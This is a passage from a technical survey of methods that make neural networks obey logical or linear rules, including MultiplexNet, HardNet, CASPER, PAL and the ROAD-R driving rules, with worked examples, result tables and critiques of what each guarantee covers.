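| DL2 penalty | 85.8% | 84.3% | 75.3% |
| Custom two-step design | 100% | 84.7% | 71.2% |
| MultiplexNet | 100% | 85.4% | 74.4% |

MultiplexNet's superclass accuracy was 1.4 percentage points higher than the plain network's, but its class accuracy was 0.6 points lower. The DL2 penalty hardly changed how often the network's outputs satisfied the rule.

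This rule requires the network to be confident, whether or not it is right. The derivation in the preprint also makes the coded rule stricter than the stated one. With a 95% threshold, each of the five classes in the chosen superclass must have at least 19 times the combined probability of the 95 classes outside it. Together the five then get at least 95/96 of the probability, or about 99%. A network that picks the wrong superclass for one image in seven would be almost certain each time, and would still satisfy the rule perfectly. In a safety-critical system, such false certainty could do more harm than a violation of the rule.

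### Four limits

The sum over branches becomes impractical for rules whose DNF grows exponentially. For example, the version of the CIFAR-100 rule that Fischer and colleagues used for DL2 requires the probability of each of the 20 superclasses to be close to 0 or close to 1, which expands into more than a million combinations. Hoernle and colleagues cut these to 20 by observing that the probabilities add up to 1, so exactly one superclass can be close to 1. Many rules can't be shortened this way. Hoernle and colleagues expect later work to use other ways of writing formulas, but concede that each will suit only some problems.

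An expert may know that dogs have four legs and fish have gills, but no one can write "leg" as an inequality between pixel values. Even if someone could, the rule would fail on a photograph that shows only a dog's head, and enforcing it there would hinder training. Hoernle and colleagues accept this as a general difficulty of stating knowledge in logic. A separate network could detect the legs first, but the guarantee would then cover only that network's output, as with the driving network that fails to recognise a red light.

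MultiplexNet's rules refer only to outputs. Pal and Li (2026) object in *DisjunctiveNet* that MultiplexNet cannot express a rule such as "if the input shows a fault, keep the speed below 10". The softplus arithmetic does not require a fixed limit, so engineers could probably compute the limit from each input and pass it to the branch. But the published method does not define such rules, and the experiments did not test them.

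Breaking a rule is sometimes the lesser harm. A car that must stop completely at every stop sign might need to drive on to avoid a lorry whose brakes have failed, and a hard constraint makes that impossible. Hoernle and colleagues raise this objection and reply that experts still need to define the limits within which a system operates, so that engineers can test and design for known worst cases.

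The reply is a good argument for writing limits down, but it does not help the car in front of the lorry. The rule could include an exception, "stop, or there is an emergency", but MultiplexNet lets the network choose which alternative to satisfy. If "emergency" is one of the network's own outputs, the network can set it to true, and the car can drive through any stop sign without breaking the rule. The exception is safe only if something reliable outside the network detects emergencies. A soft constraint avoids the deadlock, but it also permits violations when there is no emergency.

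### Rules that depend on the input

DeepSaDe uses a constraint solver to choose the weights of the last layer, and handles rules of the form "if the input meets condition P, the output must meet condition C". Goyal and colleagues add connections that copy the inputs mentioned in P, such as a salary, directly to the last layer, so the solver can refer to them. The solver must also account for every value that the other neurons feeding this layer could take, so the method calculates limits on those values layer by layer, starting from the limits on the inputs. For example, if a and b both lie between 0 and 1, a neuron that computes 2a − b must lie between −1 and 2. If the last layer obeys the rule everywhere within the final limits, the network obeys it for every input within the original limits.

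Those original limits usually come from the smallest and largest values in the training data, so the guarantee does not cover an applicant who earns more than anyone in the data. The guarantee also breaks down temporarily during training, because adjusting the earlier layers changes the last layer's inputs. The algorithm therefore keeps only versions of the network from just after a solver step.

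HardNet, which Min and Azizan presented in 2025, needs no solver. It corrects each output with a single formula, which Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026), in *HardNet++*, describe as

corrected output = y − Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹r,

where y is the raw output, A contains the coefficients of the rules and r the amount by which y violates each one. Both the coefficients and the limits can depend on the input.

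Suppose a network divides power between two pumps. Together they may use at most 1 unit, and the first needs at least 0.8. The raw output gives each pump 1 unit. Correcting only for the shared limit with the smallest possible change gives each pump 0.5, which is less than the first needs. HardNet's formula instead gives the first pump 1 and the second 0, because it moves the output parallel to the boundary of any rule that already holds.

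This works only if the rules are linearly independent, so there can be no more rules than outputs. A lower and an upper limit on the same quantity count as one rule. A robot with two controls and several obstacles to avoid easily has too many rules. *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that HardNet's corrected output can then fall outside the permitted region.

CAffNet avoids this by trying many corrections. For each small group of rules, it computes a point where those rules hold exactly at their limits. It discards points that break any other rule and returns the remaining one closest to the raw output. The guarantee covers any number of linear rules, as long as at least one output satisfies them all. The method is slow because m rules can form up to 2ᵐ − 1 groups. In a test with five outputs, five inequalities and three equations, CAffNet took about 1,300 milliseconds to process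 the test set, compared with under 2 milliseconds for HardNet. A version that tries fewer groups took about 714 milliseconds.

Unlike the MultiplexNet experiments, one of Zhao and colleagues' tests concerns safety, though only in simulation. A network steered a wheeled robot past three obstacles whose positions it was given.

| Controller | Rules violated | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Network with a penalty | 2.60% | 438,000 |
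| HardNet with a penalty | 2.60% | 451,000 |
| CAffNet | 0% | 862,000 |

Avoiding every violation roughly doubled the combined measure of distance from the goal and steering effort. In the routes that Zhao and colleagues plot, the robot hit an obstacle with both of the other controllers. When they added the correction only after training, the robot got stuck near an obstacle and never reached the goal, so an after-the-fact correction that works for artificial data may be a poor choice for a controller. They warn that the method guarantees only that the stated rules are met, not that the list of rules is complete or the model of the robot is accurate.

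### Curved limits

All these corrections need linear rules, but a round obstacle gives a curved limit. HardNet++ approximates the curve by a straight line near the current output, corrects the output, and repeats. With HardNet's original formula, the output can get stuck during this process, because each step must run parallel to the boundaries of rules that already hold. Goertzen and colleagues therefore add a small damping term, εI, to AAᵀ, which lets the output move slightly towards those boundaries.

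In HardNet++, the total violation provably shrinks exponentially with the number of steps if some output satisfies all the rules, the rules change smoothly, the damping is large enough, and the violation never levels off before it reaches zero. A small violation can still remain after any finite number of steps, so HardNet++ provides a hard constraint only up to a tolerance.

Goertzen and colleagues measured the remaining rule violations in a simulated vehicle that had to plan ten steps ahead around an elliptical obstacle. The plan had 50 variables and 80 constraints, and the layer made 500 corrections. Over 100 starting positions, the largest violation of the obstacle rule was 0.0057, where the required value was 1, compared with 0.0446 for a network trained with a penalty. The layer's plans scored on average 1.4% worse than the best possible plans on the planning objective, compared with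 24.8% worse for the penalty network. The largest error in the equations of motion was 0.058, about ten times the obstacle violation, so the vehicle could not follow some planned movements exactly. An engineer could allow for such errors with a safety margin around the obstacle.

### Alternatives and inputs together

HardNet, HardNet++ and CAffNet require every rule to hold at once, so they cannot directly express "or". The robot's obstacle rule contains an "or", since the robot must be beyond at least one edge of each obstacle. Zhao and colleagues replaced this rule with a single, slightly stricter inequality. DisjunctiveNet handles "or" rules directly, and its rules can depend on the input.

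Pal and Li give an example with one output between 0 and 10 and two rules, "y ≤ 3 or y ≥ 6" and "y ≤ 4 or y ≥ 7". Together they allow the ranges 0 to 3 and 7 to 10. If the raw output is 4.5, the nearest allowed value is 3. Fast optimisation methods need a region without gaps, but filling the gap would allow 4.5.

Pal and Li solve this by recording distances before they fill the gap. They pair each allowed output with its distance from 4.5, so 3 has a distance of 1.5 and 7 has a distance of 2.5. On the straight line between these two pairs, the value 4.5 has a distance of about 1.9 instead of 0. The smallest distance is now at 3, so the layer returns 3.

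The guarantee holds only if some output satisfies all the rules that apply to the input, and if the solver returns a corner of the filled region. The second condition matters when there is a tie. For example, if the raw output is 5, both 3 and 7 are 2 away, and so is every point on the line between them. A solver that stops in the middle would return 5, which breaks both rules. The simplex method, a standard algorithm, always returns a corner.

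DisjunctiveNet still expands the rules into DNF, so the number of combinations can grow exponentially. With five rules applying at once, a prediction took about 0.013 seconds. With ten, the optimisation problem had 25,097 constraints and took 0.92 seconds, long enough for a car at 50 km/h to travel almost 13 metres. A faster version that fills the gaps for each rule separately took 0.008 seconds, but it can return forbidden outputs.

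Pal and Li tested the method on a simulated cooling system with seven rules, such as "if it is hot outside, run the chiller at 0.45 or more, or the fan at 0.75 or more". The full version's outputs satisfied the rules in every test case, including those with hotter and more humid conditions than in training. Its predictions were also more accurate than those of networks with penalties. However, the correct answers came from an optimiser that followed the same rules, which favours any method that enforces them.

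A second test, identifying types of blood cell from gene activity, used less reliable rules. For example, if a certain gene is active, one of a few cell types must get a high probability. For some cells the rules contradicted each other, so the layer returned the raw output unchanged. Pal and Li report that the full version satisfied the rules for essentially all cells whose rules did not conflict. Their detailed tables give averages of 88% to 95%, which may include cells with conflicting rules. With only 12 training cells, the rules raised the F1 score, a measure of accuracy averaged here over cell types, from 0.23 to 0.33. With the largest training set, the network did better without the rules, scoring 0.71 compared with 0.67 with them.

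### Allowed but unrealistic

The empty boxes in the first MultiplexNet experiment illustrate a more general weakness. *Generate in the Chart, Not on the Boundary* (Upreti and Belle, 2026) examines this weakness for artificial data. In a record of a taxi ride, the drop-off must come after the pick-up. The constraint layer of Stoian and colleagues repairs an impossible record by moving the invalid value to the nearest permitted one. The drop-off then comes just after the pick-up, so the ride lasts almost no time. Every record satisfies the rule, but the durations look nothing like those of real rides.

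Upreti and Belle measured this by comparing how far real and artificial records were from breaking each rule. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. On taxi-ride data and three kinds of chemical data, the constraint layer scored between 0.57 and 1.00, although all its records were valid. Common column-by-column checks did not reveal the problem.

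Their alternative, function-symbol grounding, computes the constrained value from the others. The network outputs a pick-up time and a raw number, and the drop-off time is the pick-up time plus the softplus of that number. MultiplexNet uses the same method to keep one output above another. Upreti and Belle add the duration as a separate input to the second network, which learns to tell real records from artificial ones. Pick-up times may spread over weeks while durations differ by minutes, so a network that receives only the two times can hardly detect a wrong duration. With this change, the distances fell to between 0.04 and 0.10, and every record was still valid.

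The guarantee covers any set of linear inequalities that can all hold at once, but Upreti and Belle leave rules with "or" to future work. The method is also unsuitable for quantities that often take exactly the same value, such as small counts, because softplus spreads them out. On five of the six datasets that Stoian and colleagues had used, applying the method to every rule gave worse results than the constraint layer. A hybrid that chooses between the two methods for each variable outperformed the constraint layer on three datasets and matched it on the other three.

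## From semantic probabilistic layers to CASPER: guaranteed rules on combinations of labels

MultiplexNet needs one branch for each way of satisfying a rule, and some rules have far too many. For example, a network that marks a route on a 12-by-12 map should output only connected routes from one corner to the opposite corner. In DNF, this rule has trillions of alternatives, according to Ahmed and colleagues. Their 2022 semantic probabilistic layer gives the same guarantee for true-or-false outputs without listing the alternatives. It uses the kind of circuit that makes semantic loss fast to compute.

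### Deleting the forbidden assignments

The layer multiplies two functions. The first, q, is the network's probability for each assignment y, given the input x. The second, c, is 1 if the assignment satisfies the rule and 0 if it doesn't. The products no longer add up to 1, so the layer divides each by their sum, Z:

p(y | x) = q(y | x) × c(x, y) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ q(y | x) × c(x, y).

For the driving network with p(R) = 0.9 and p(G) = 0.3, Z is 0.73.

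| R (red light) | G (go) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.27 | 0 |
| true | false | 0.63 | 0.863 |
| false | true | 0.03 | 0.041 |
| false | false | 0.07 | 0.096 |

The probability of going falls from 0.3 to 0.041, as intended. The probability of a red light also falls slightly, from 0.9 to 0.863, because the deleted assignment contained a red light. This side effect can be dangerous with other outputs. If p(R) = 0.6 and p(G) = 0.9, the same calculation gives "not red, go" a probability of 0.783 and cuts the probability of a red light to 0.13, so the car drives off while still satisfying the rule.

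Ahmed and colleagues train the network and the layer together by minimising −ln p(y) for the correct assignment. If the correct assignment is "red, don't go", the loss is −ln 0.863 ≈ 0.147 with the layer and −ln 0.63 ≈ 0.462 without it. The difference, 0.315, equals the semantic loss of these outputs. With independent outputs, the layer therefore subtracts from the training loss the same amount that semantic loss would add. Training no longer discourages the raw network from putting probability on forbidden assignments, so the network may break the rule more often if someone later removes the layer.

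This freedom lets the network express distributions that independent outputs cannot express on their own. For the scene with the lorry, raw outputs of p(R) = p(G) = 0.99 give an almost even split between "red, don't go" and "not red, go". Without the layer, the same network would give the forbidden combination a probability of 0.98. Rules about many labels need a more flexible q, so the layer can mix several independent predictors, or the network can set weights inside the rule's circuit.

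### More valid routes and more correct ones

Ahmed and colleagues tested the layer on the same Warcraft maps as semantic loss, with an image of the terrain as the input.

| Network | Valid routes | Exactly correct routes | Single labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56.9% | 55.0% | 97.7% |
| Semantic loss | 61.2% | 59.4% | 97.7% |
| Semantic probabilistic layer | 100% | 78.2% | 96.3% |

Valid routes rose by 43 percentage points over the plain network, and correct routes rose by about half as much, 23 points. The accuracy of single labels fell slightly. This can happen because a broken route may miss only one cell, while a valid but wrong route can cross a different part of the map. Ahmed and colleagues report that the wrong routes had a total cost close to that of the best ones.

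The layer also did better on the two small tasks from the semantic loss experiments. It found 37.6% of the shortest paths, compared with 28.5% for semantic loss, and 20.8% of the sushi rankings, compared with 15.0%. All of its answers obeyed the rule, but most were still wrong.

### One label at a time

CCN+, which Eleonora Giunchiglia and three co-authors published in 2024, settles the labels one by one, in a chosen order, instead of weighing complete assignments. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) describes the correction as clamping. The labels already settled leave an interval of permitted values for the next one, and the layer moves the network's output into this interval if it lies outside.

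The order in which the layer settles the labels can change what the car does. Suppose again that p(R) = 0.6 and p(G) = 0.9. If the layer settles R first, it outputs that the light is red, so G must be false and the car stops. If it settles G first, the car goes and R must be false. Both results obey the rule, so for a safety rule it makes sense to settle what the network perceives before what the car does.

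Correcting labels separately seems to reduce accuracy somewhat. Ahmed and colleagues compared their semantic probabilistic layer with an earlier method from the same family as CCN+ on twelve datasets in which labels form a hierarchy, so that "cat" implies "animal". Both methods always obeyed the hierarchy, but the layer got every label right significantly more often on eleven of the datasets. On images of microscopic algae, it did so for 58.7% of images, compared with 48.2% for the earlier method.

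*Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt, 2026) tested CCN+ itself on artificial tasks with random rules. Each rule was a set of clauses, each made of conditions joined by "or", and the output had to satisfy every clause. It compared CCN+ with two alternatives. The first used a solver to correct the plain network's output by changing the fewest labels needed to satisfy the rule. The second was a sequential model, which predicts each label from the labels before it and is not given the rule.

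| Clauses per label | CCN+ | Solver repair | Sequential model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.0% | +3.9% | +7.5% |
| 3 | 0.0% | +2.9% | +6.2% |
| 4 | −1.6% | +1.6% | +3.1% |

The figures are changes in accuracy relative to the plain network. Those for CCN+ are small enough to be noise, while solver repair improved accuracy every time. The sequential model was the most accurate and broke the rule in at most 1.1% of cases in these three settings, compared with 4% to 10% for the plain network. Because it doesn't guarantee that its outputs follow the rule, Buleshnyi and colleagues suggest adding solver repair to it. The benefit of repair shrank with more data, from 5.3% with 80 training examples to 1.7% with 16,000.

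The clauses in these tasks are random, so they may not resemble real rules. The correction with the fewest changes is also not always the safest. When the driving network outputs "red" and "go", changing either label satisfies the rule, so the solver's criterion does not favour stopping.

### How CASPER corrects a prediction

CASPER, which appeared in November 2026, also settles outputs in order, but it works directly with outputs that have several possible values, such as colour. CCN+ has to split colour into one yes-or-no label per value, which adds labels and rules.

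In an example from Konathala and colleagues, a network gives yellow a probability of 0.3, red 0.5 and blue 0.2, but the rule requires yellow. CASPER searches for nearby probabilities that make yellow the most likely label by a small margin, here 0.01.

1. It finds the other colours whose probability is at least yellow's minus the margin. Only red qualifies.
2. It adds up the probabilities of yellow and red and the margin, and halves the result. Yellow gets (0.3 + 0.5 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.405.
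3. It gives red 0.01 less, which is 0.395, and leaves blue at 0.2.

If the rule permits several colours, CASPER chooses the one with the highest raw probability. Its corrected probabilities are not always the closest possible to the raw ones. For example, if yellow starts at 0.1, red at 0.75 and blue at 0.15, the closest solution averages only yellow and red, giving each about 0.425, while CASPER averages all three, giving each about 0.33. This approximation affects training, but Konathala and colleagues prove that it selects the same colour as the closest solution. It is also faster because it needs no sorting.

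When a layer sets several outputs in turn, an early choice can leave no permitted value for a later one. For example, if yellow things must be circles and big things must be triangles, a layer that chose "yellow" and "big" would have no permitted shape left. CASPER avoids this by compiling the rules once, before the network is used. Working back from the last output to the first, the compiler finds such clashes and adds rules about earlier outputs to prevent them. In this example, it adds the rule "nothing is both yellow and big". When the layer then sets the outputs from first to last, each one always has at least one permitted value.

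The full example in *CASPER* uses colour, shape and size, with the rule that anything big or yellow is a circle. If the network predicts a small yellow square, settling the colour first changes the shape to a circle, while settling the shape first changes the colour.

Choosing the most likely permitted value at each step does not always produce the most likely permitted combination. If p(R) = 0.6, p(G) = 0.9 and the light is decided first, CASPER outputs "red, don't go", which had a probability of 0.06 before the correction, while "not red, go" had 0.36. Here the less likely answer is the safer one, but in a task with one correct output, choosing values one step at a time can reduce accuracy.

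### Valid routes on larger maps

Konathala and colleagues compared several methods on Warcraft maps of two sizes. Two of them, Scallop and DeepSoftLog, use the route rule only in training, where they reward a high probability of a valid route. In the table, "best" means that no other route costs less, and a dash means that the method exceeded the time limit.

| Method | 12 by 12: valid | 12 by 12: best | 30 by 30: valid | 30 by 30: best |
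|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 62.5% | 59.7% | 6.4% | 5.1% |
| Scallop | 66.1% | 63.6% | – | – |
| DeepSoftLog | 68.3% | 65.1% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Semantic probabilistic layer | – | – | – | – |
| CCN+ | 100% | 74.2% | – | – |
| CASPER | 100% | 78.7% | 100% | 12.1% |

On the large maps, every route CASPER produced was valid, but only 12.1% were the best. About 40% cost at most a tenth more than the best route. As on the 4-by-4 grids, the rule does not determine which valid route is best.

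An engineer who needed good routes would probably have the network estimate the cost of each cell and use a standard shortest-path algorithm to find the route, which would then always be valid. Konathala and colleagues call such methods a strong alternative for this task, but left them out because they wanted to test networks that predict the route directly.

CASPER left a similar gap between compliance and accuracy on sums of handwritten digits. The rule required the predicted total to equal the sum of the predicted digits. With 256 digits, the plain network satisfied the rule in 0.7% of cases and CASPER in all cases, but CASPER's total was correct in only 10.3%. CASPER classified 98.5% of the digits correctly, which still leaves about four errors per sum.

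### Constraining in training or at inference

To find out where the improvement comes from, Konathala and colleagues switched CASPER on and off separately in training and at inference.

| CASPER active | 12 by 12: valid | 12 by 12: best | 30 by 30: valid | 30 by 30: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 62.5% | 59.7% | 6.4% | 5.1% |
| Only in training | 60.5% | 57.8% | 9.4% | 5.7% |
| Only at inference | 100% | 78.3% | 100% | 11.5% |
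| In both | 100% | 78.7% | 100% | 12.1% |

Nearly all the benefit comes from correcting the trained network's output. Training with the layer as well, rather than using it only at inference, raised the share of best routes by 0.4 points on small maps and 0.6 on large ones, which is within the variation between runs. Someone who cannot retrain a network could therefore add CASPER afterwards and lose little. By contrast, the simulated robot got stuck near an obstacle when its correction came only after training. Each correction to the robot also changed the situations it met next, which doesn't happen when a network gives a single route on a map.

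The training-only experiment did not test semantic loss, so its result is not direct evidence against penalties of that kind. During training, CASPER repaired each output before the main loss measured its error, so that loss did not penalise the raw network for breaking the rule. The repair also removes part of the training signal. In the colour example, yellow and red share a pooled value, so the main loss pushes both raw probabilities in the same direction by the same amount and cannot train the network to prefer yellow. Konathala and colleagues compensate by adding a term that penalises the distance between the raw and repaired probabilities. This term mildly penalises violations, but even with it, training alone did not produce more valid routes on the small maps.

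Scallop and DeepSoftLog, which test penalties more directly, raised the share of valid routes on small maps by 3.6 and 5.8 percentage points. Ahmed and colleagues measured a similar gain of 4.3 points for semantic loss in their Warcraft test. DeepSoftLog did not help on the large maps. The much larger gains from semantic loss on the 4-by-4 grids show that the effect of a penalty depends heavily on the task. A penalty alone did not eliminate violations in any of these tests.

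### What the guarantee costs

The semantic probabilistic layer timed out on 12-by-12 maps in Konathala and colleagues' tests, although it had run on maps of that size in its own paper. The two papers describe a route differently. Ahmed and colleagues used one label for each of the 144 cells, and give the size of the compiled circuit as 10¹⁰. Konathala and colleagues describe the route as a walk, with one output per step for the cell reached. To run the older layer on this description, they gave it a true-or-false variable for every legal move at every step, which comes to tens of thousands of variables. They also stopped any method that needed more than five seconds per training example. The time-outs therefore show only that the layer is too slow under these conditions.

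Where the older layer did run, it may have been more accurate than CASPER. It raised the share of exactly correct routes from 55.0% to 78.2%, while CASPER raised it from 58.5% to 73.9%. The comparison is rough because the set-ups differed, but choosing one step at a time, as CASPER does, would probably reduce accuracy somewhat.

Konathala and colleagues chose the walk because it keeps compilation affordable. The time that compilation takes grows at most in proportion to

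(r + n) × kʷ⁺¹,

where r is the number of clauses, n the number of outputs and k the largest number of values that any output can have. The exponent contains the conflict width w, the largest number of earlier outputs linked to any single output, including links that compilation adds. With yes-or-no outputs, each extra unit of width doubles the bound. If the rules describe a route through conditions on neighbouring cells, w grows with the size of the map. In a walk, each step depends only on the step before it, so w is 1 on any map. The drawback is that a walk can cross itself, so a program has to cut out the loops afterwards.

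The width also depends on the order of the outputs. For example, a rule might forbid ten different manoeuvres at a red light. If the light comes first, each manoeuvre is linked to one earlier output, so w is 1. If the light comes last, it is linked to ten earlier outputs, so w is 10 and the bound is 512 times as high. Here the order with the lower bound also puts perception before action, but this is not guaranteed for other rules.

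A good order does not help with every rule. Compiling the rules reveals whether any output can satisfy them all, which is an NP-complete problem, so no compilation method can be fast in all cases unless P = NP. The semantic probabilistic layer, which relies on compiled circuits, has the same exponential worst case.

Sudoku was already too hard for CASPER's compiler, because every cell shares a row, column or box with many others, which makes the width very large. Konathala and colleagues instead applied CASPER separately to each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes. This does not guarantee a valid board, since correcting a row can introduce an error in a column. The layer still raised the share of fully correct boards to 66.0%, compared with 25.2% for the best competing method, and a conventional solver then repaired some of the remaining boards.

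### Permitted regions for real numbers

CASPER works only with outputs that have a finite list of possible values. *A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction* (Kurscheidt, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) extends the semantic probabilistic layer to real-valued outputs. Its layer, PAL, accepts rules that combine linear inequalities with "and", "or" and "not", such as "stay on the map and outside this triangle".

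The principle is the same, but the sum Z becomes an integral over the permitted region. Suppose a network spreads its prediction for a speed evenly between 0 and 10, and the rule is "at most 3 or at least 6". The permitted speeds have a total probability of 0.7. PAL sets the density to zero between 3 and 6 and divides it by 0.7 elsewhere.

Real predictions are less even and the regions have more dimensions, which makes exact integration hard. Kurscheidt and colleagues therefore describe the prediction with polynomials, squared so that no probability is negative. They cut the permitted region into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, on which a known formula integrates polynomials exactly. If the region stays the same, they do this only once, before training, because only the polynomial's coefficients change between inputs. For one map with many obstacles, the integration took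 17 seconds.

They tested PAL on drone footage of pedestrians, cyclists and cars on the Stanford campus, after marking by hand the areas where nobody could go. The network received five points on the path of a person or vehicle and had to predict the other positions. They compared PAL with a network that outputs a mixture of 50 bell curves and does not use the rule, and with DeepSeaProbLog, which outputs a single bell curve and rewards compliance in training. A higher log-likelihood means that the model assigned more probability to the positions that occurred.

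| Model | Scene 1: log-likelihood | Scene 1: forbidden positions | Scene 2: log-likelihood | Scene 2: forbidden positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | −2.08 | 0% | −2.23 | 0% |
| Mixture of bell curves | −2.64 | about 21% | −2.39 | about 15% |
| DeepSeaProbLog | −3.87 | about 49% | −3.61 | about 36% |

PAL obeyed the rule and also predicted better. DeepSeaProbLog broke the rule most often, even though it was the only method rewarded during training for obeying it. This is probably because a single bell curve cannot take a shape that goes around a building.

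PAL can also use a second integral to compute the probability that the predicted position lies in an area blocked by an obstacle that was absent in training. But integration takes much more computation as the number of outputs grows, and the drone test had only two outputs, the coordinates of one position. The guarantee applies to each position separately, so two permitted positions can lie on opposite sides of a wall.

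## Traffic rules on driving data, and rules obeyed with the wrong concepts

A carmaker needs evidence from real streets, which tests on game maps and sums of digits can't provide. Two driving datasets, ROAD-R and BDD-OIA, come with written rules. The rules in ROAD-R limit how a network may describe the road users and traffic lights in a video. Those in BDD-OIA link what the network recognises in a scene to what the car may do. Experiments on BDD-OIA show that a network can obey every rule and usually choose the right action while misidentifying much of what is in the scene.

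### 243 rules for road videos

*ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) added logical rules to an existing set of 22 videos, each about eight minutes long, filmed from a car in Oxford. Boxes in each frame mark road users and traffic lights, and each box has some of 41 labels. Ten labels name the agent, such as "pedestrian" or "bus", 19 name an action or signal, such as "brake" or "red traffic light", and 12 name a location, such as "left pavement".

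The researchers wrote a list of rules by hand, removed those that followed from others, and kept only the ones that every labelled box obeyed. Of the 243 that remained, 214 forbid two labels from occurring together, such as "a traffic light cannot be red and green at the same time". Most of the others limit which agents can do what, such as "if something is crossing, it is a pedestrian or a cyclist". One rule requires every box to have an agent, and another requires every agent except a traffic light to have a location. Together the rules allow about 5 million of the 2.2 trillion possible combinations of labels.

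These rules only exclude descriptions that make no sense; they don't govern how the car drives. Giunchiglia and colleagues left out rules like "pedestrians should cross at crossings" because real pedestrians break them. A detector that had to obey such a rule could not report someone crossing in the wrong place, which is when detection matters most.

Some bad rules pass a check against the labels. One rule on the list is "a cyclist cannot brake". The definition of the braking label mentions brake lights, so the annotators may never have used it for bicycles. Another rule forbids a light from being red and amber at once, although British traffic lights show this combination just before green. Both rules hold for every label in the dataset, but as hard constraints they would prevent a detector from ever reporting a braking cyclist or a light that is both red and amber.

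The check can also remove good rules. The researchers had to drop the rule that nothing can move towards the car and away from it at the same time, because some incorrect labels violated it. Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2023), in the journal version of *ROAD-R*, therefore recommend writing the rules before labelling the videos, so that the rules can expose labelling errors.

### How often detectors broke the rules

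Giunchiglia and colleagues trained six video detectors on this data, using designs published between 2017 and 2019. At every cut-off from 0.1 to 0.9, more than 90% of the predictions broke at least one rule, and at 0.9, 99% did. Most predictions broke about two rules.

These figures probably overstate how often the detectors made contradictory predictions. With a high cut-off, many boxes may end up with no labels, and an empty box breaks two rules, the one that requires an agent and the one that requires a location. But all six detectors did sometimes predict that a traffic light was both red and green. Higher accuracy did not always mean better compliance, since one of the more accurate detectors broke more rules than a less accurate one.

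### Penalties improved accuracy, corrections ensured compliance

Giunchiglia and colleagues then tried soft and hard constraints. The soft ones were penalties from three kinds of fuzzy logic, added to the training loss. For the hard ones, a solver corrected each of the network's predictions, which took about a millisecond at most.

They compared different ways of choosing the correction. The simplest method changes as few labels as possible. The weighted version gives each change a penalty, which is higher if the detector is confident about the label and usually gets that label right. If the detector labels a light both red and green, and is better at recognising red, the weighted correction will tend to remove "green".

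The table shows averages over the six detectors. Accuracy is frame mean average precision, a score out of 100 that is higher when a detector ranks correct boxes above incorrect ones. A box counts as correct only if it overlaps the true box enough.

| Version | Predictions that obey all rules | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | under 10% | 29.57 |
| Penalty (Łukasiewicz logic) | no significant improvement | 30.25 |
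| Correction with fewest changes | 100% | 29.30 |
| Weighted correction | 100% | 29.64 |
| Penalty and weighted correction | 100% | 30.35 |

The penalty slightly improved the detectors' accuracy but barely improved their compliance. With the weighted correction, the detectors complied fully but gained little accuracy. One likely reason for the small gain is that the correction moves a changed label only just past the cut-off, which has little effect on the ranking of boxes.

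The gains are small and somewhat uncertain. Giunchiglia and colleagues report the best result over several penalty weights and cut-offs, which favours the modified detectors. With a stricter overlap requirement, the combination in the last row improved three detectors and made three slightly worse.

The weighted correction also does not account for danger. If a detector recognises green lights more reliably than red ones, the correction can turn "red and green" into "green". An engineer could set a very high penalty for removing "red", but the experiments did not test this.

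### Fewer labels, and software for the rules

Penalties helped more when labels were scarce, but Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2024), in *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving*, first had to reduce the memory that the penalty needs. A detector considers tens of thousands of candidate boxes per frame. With 55,000 boxes, ten frames, 200 rules and 50 labels, a table with one number for every combination takes about 20 gigabytes, and the standard method needs five such tables. Most rules mention only two labels, so the researchers skipped the labels that each rule does not mention. This let them train with all 243 rules on a 24-gigabyte graphics card, where the standard method could handle at most 40 rules.

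They then trained one detector with different shares of the labelled data. Of the two penalties in the table, the one based on Łukasiewicz logic treats "or" the same way as Probabilistic Soft Logic, and the one based on Gödel logic takes the larger of the two truth values.

| Share of labelled data | No penalty | Gödel | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24.49 | 26.34 | 26.24 |
| 20% | 26.81 | 30.76 | 29.13 |
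| 50% | 31.56 | 32.71 | 34.07 |
| 100% | 33.39 | 32.16 | 34.42 |

The Gödel penalty added almost four points with 20% of the labels but reduced accuracy with all of them. Semantic loss showed a similar pattern in image classification. When Stoian and colleagues also applied the penalty to unlabelled video, the largest gain with 10% of the labels rose from 1.85 to 2.75 points.

Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues (2024) released *PiShield*, a package of constraint layers for PyTorch, a widely used neural network library. The user supplies the number of outputs and a text file with one rule per line. Each rule is either a linear inequality or a list of conditions joined by "or". Users can apply the layer during training or add it after training as a guardrail.

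In the results cited for ROAD-R, training with the layer from CCN+, the method that settles labels one at a time, raised accuracy from 28.8 to 30.3 and guaranteed that outputs obeyed all 243 rules. Giunchiglia, Tatomir and colleagues report in *CCN+* that the method outperformed ordinary networks and the best earlier methods in tests on 19 datasets, including one of driving data.

The traffic light rules in a *PiShield* example file leave a gap. The outputs are "traffic light", "red", "yellow" and "green", and four lines state that a traffic light has exactly one colour. Each line starts with "not traffic light, or", so an output of "no traffic light, red, green" satisfies all four. A layer enforcing these rules could therefore repair a contradictory prediction by changing "traffic light" to "no traffic light". The ROAD-R rules avoid this by forbidding red and green together in every box.

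These results are from 2022 to 2024, and the detectors were even older, so the results do not show how often a current detector would break the rules. More recently, Buleshnyi and colleagues criticized the ROAD-R constraints as very simple, since most only rule out two labels applying together. This was one reason they built a generator for artificial tasks with harder rules.

### Stopping for the wrong reason

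In ROAD-R, people labelled everything the rules mention. Such labelling is expensive, so developers often label only the final decision and rely on the rules to teach the network the rest. The intermediate outputs the rules refer to, such as "red light" or "pedestrian", are called concepts.

In DeepProbLog, a system from 2018, a network gives each concept a probability, and a logic layer computes the probability of each action by weighted model counting. Suppose the rule is that the car stops if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and otherwise goes. If the network gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.2 and "red light" a probability of 0.5, the probability of stopping is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Training raises this probability in scenes where stopping is correct, regardless of which concept causes the stop.

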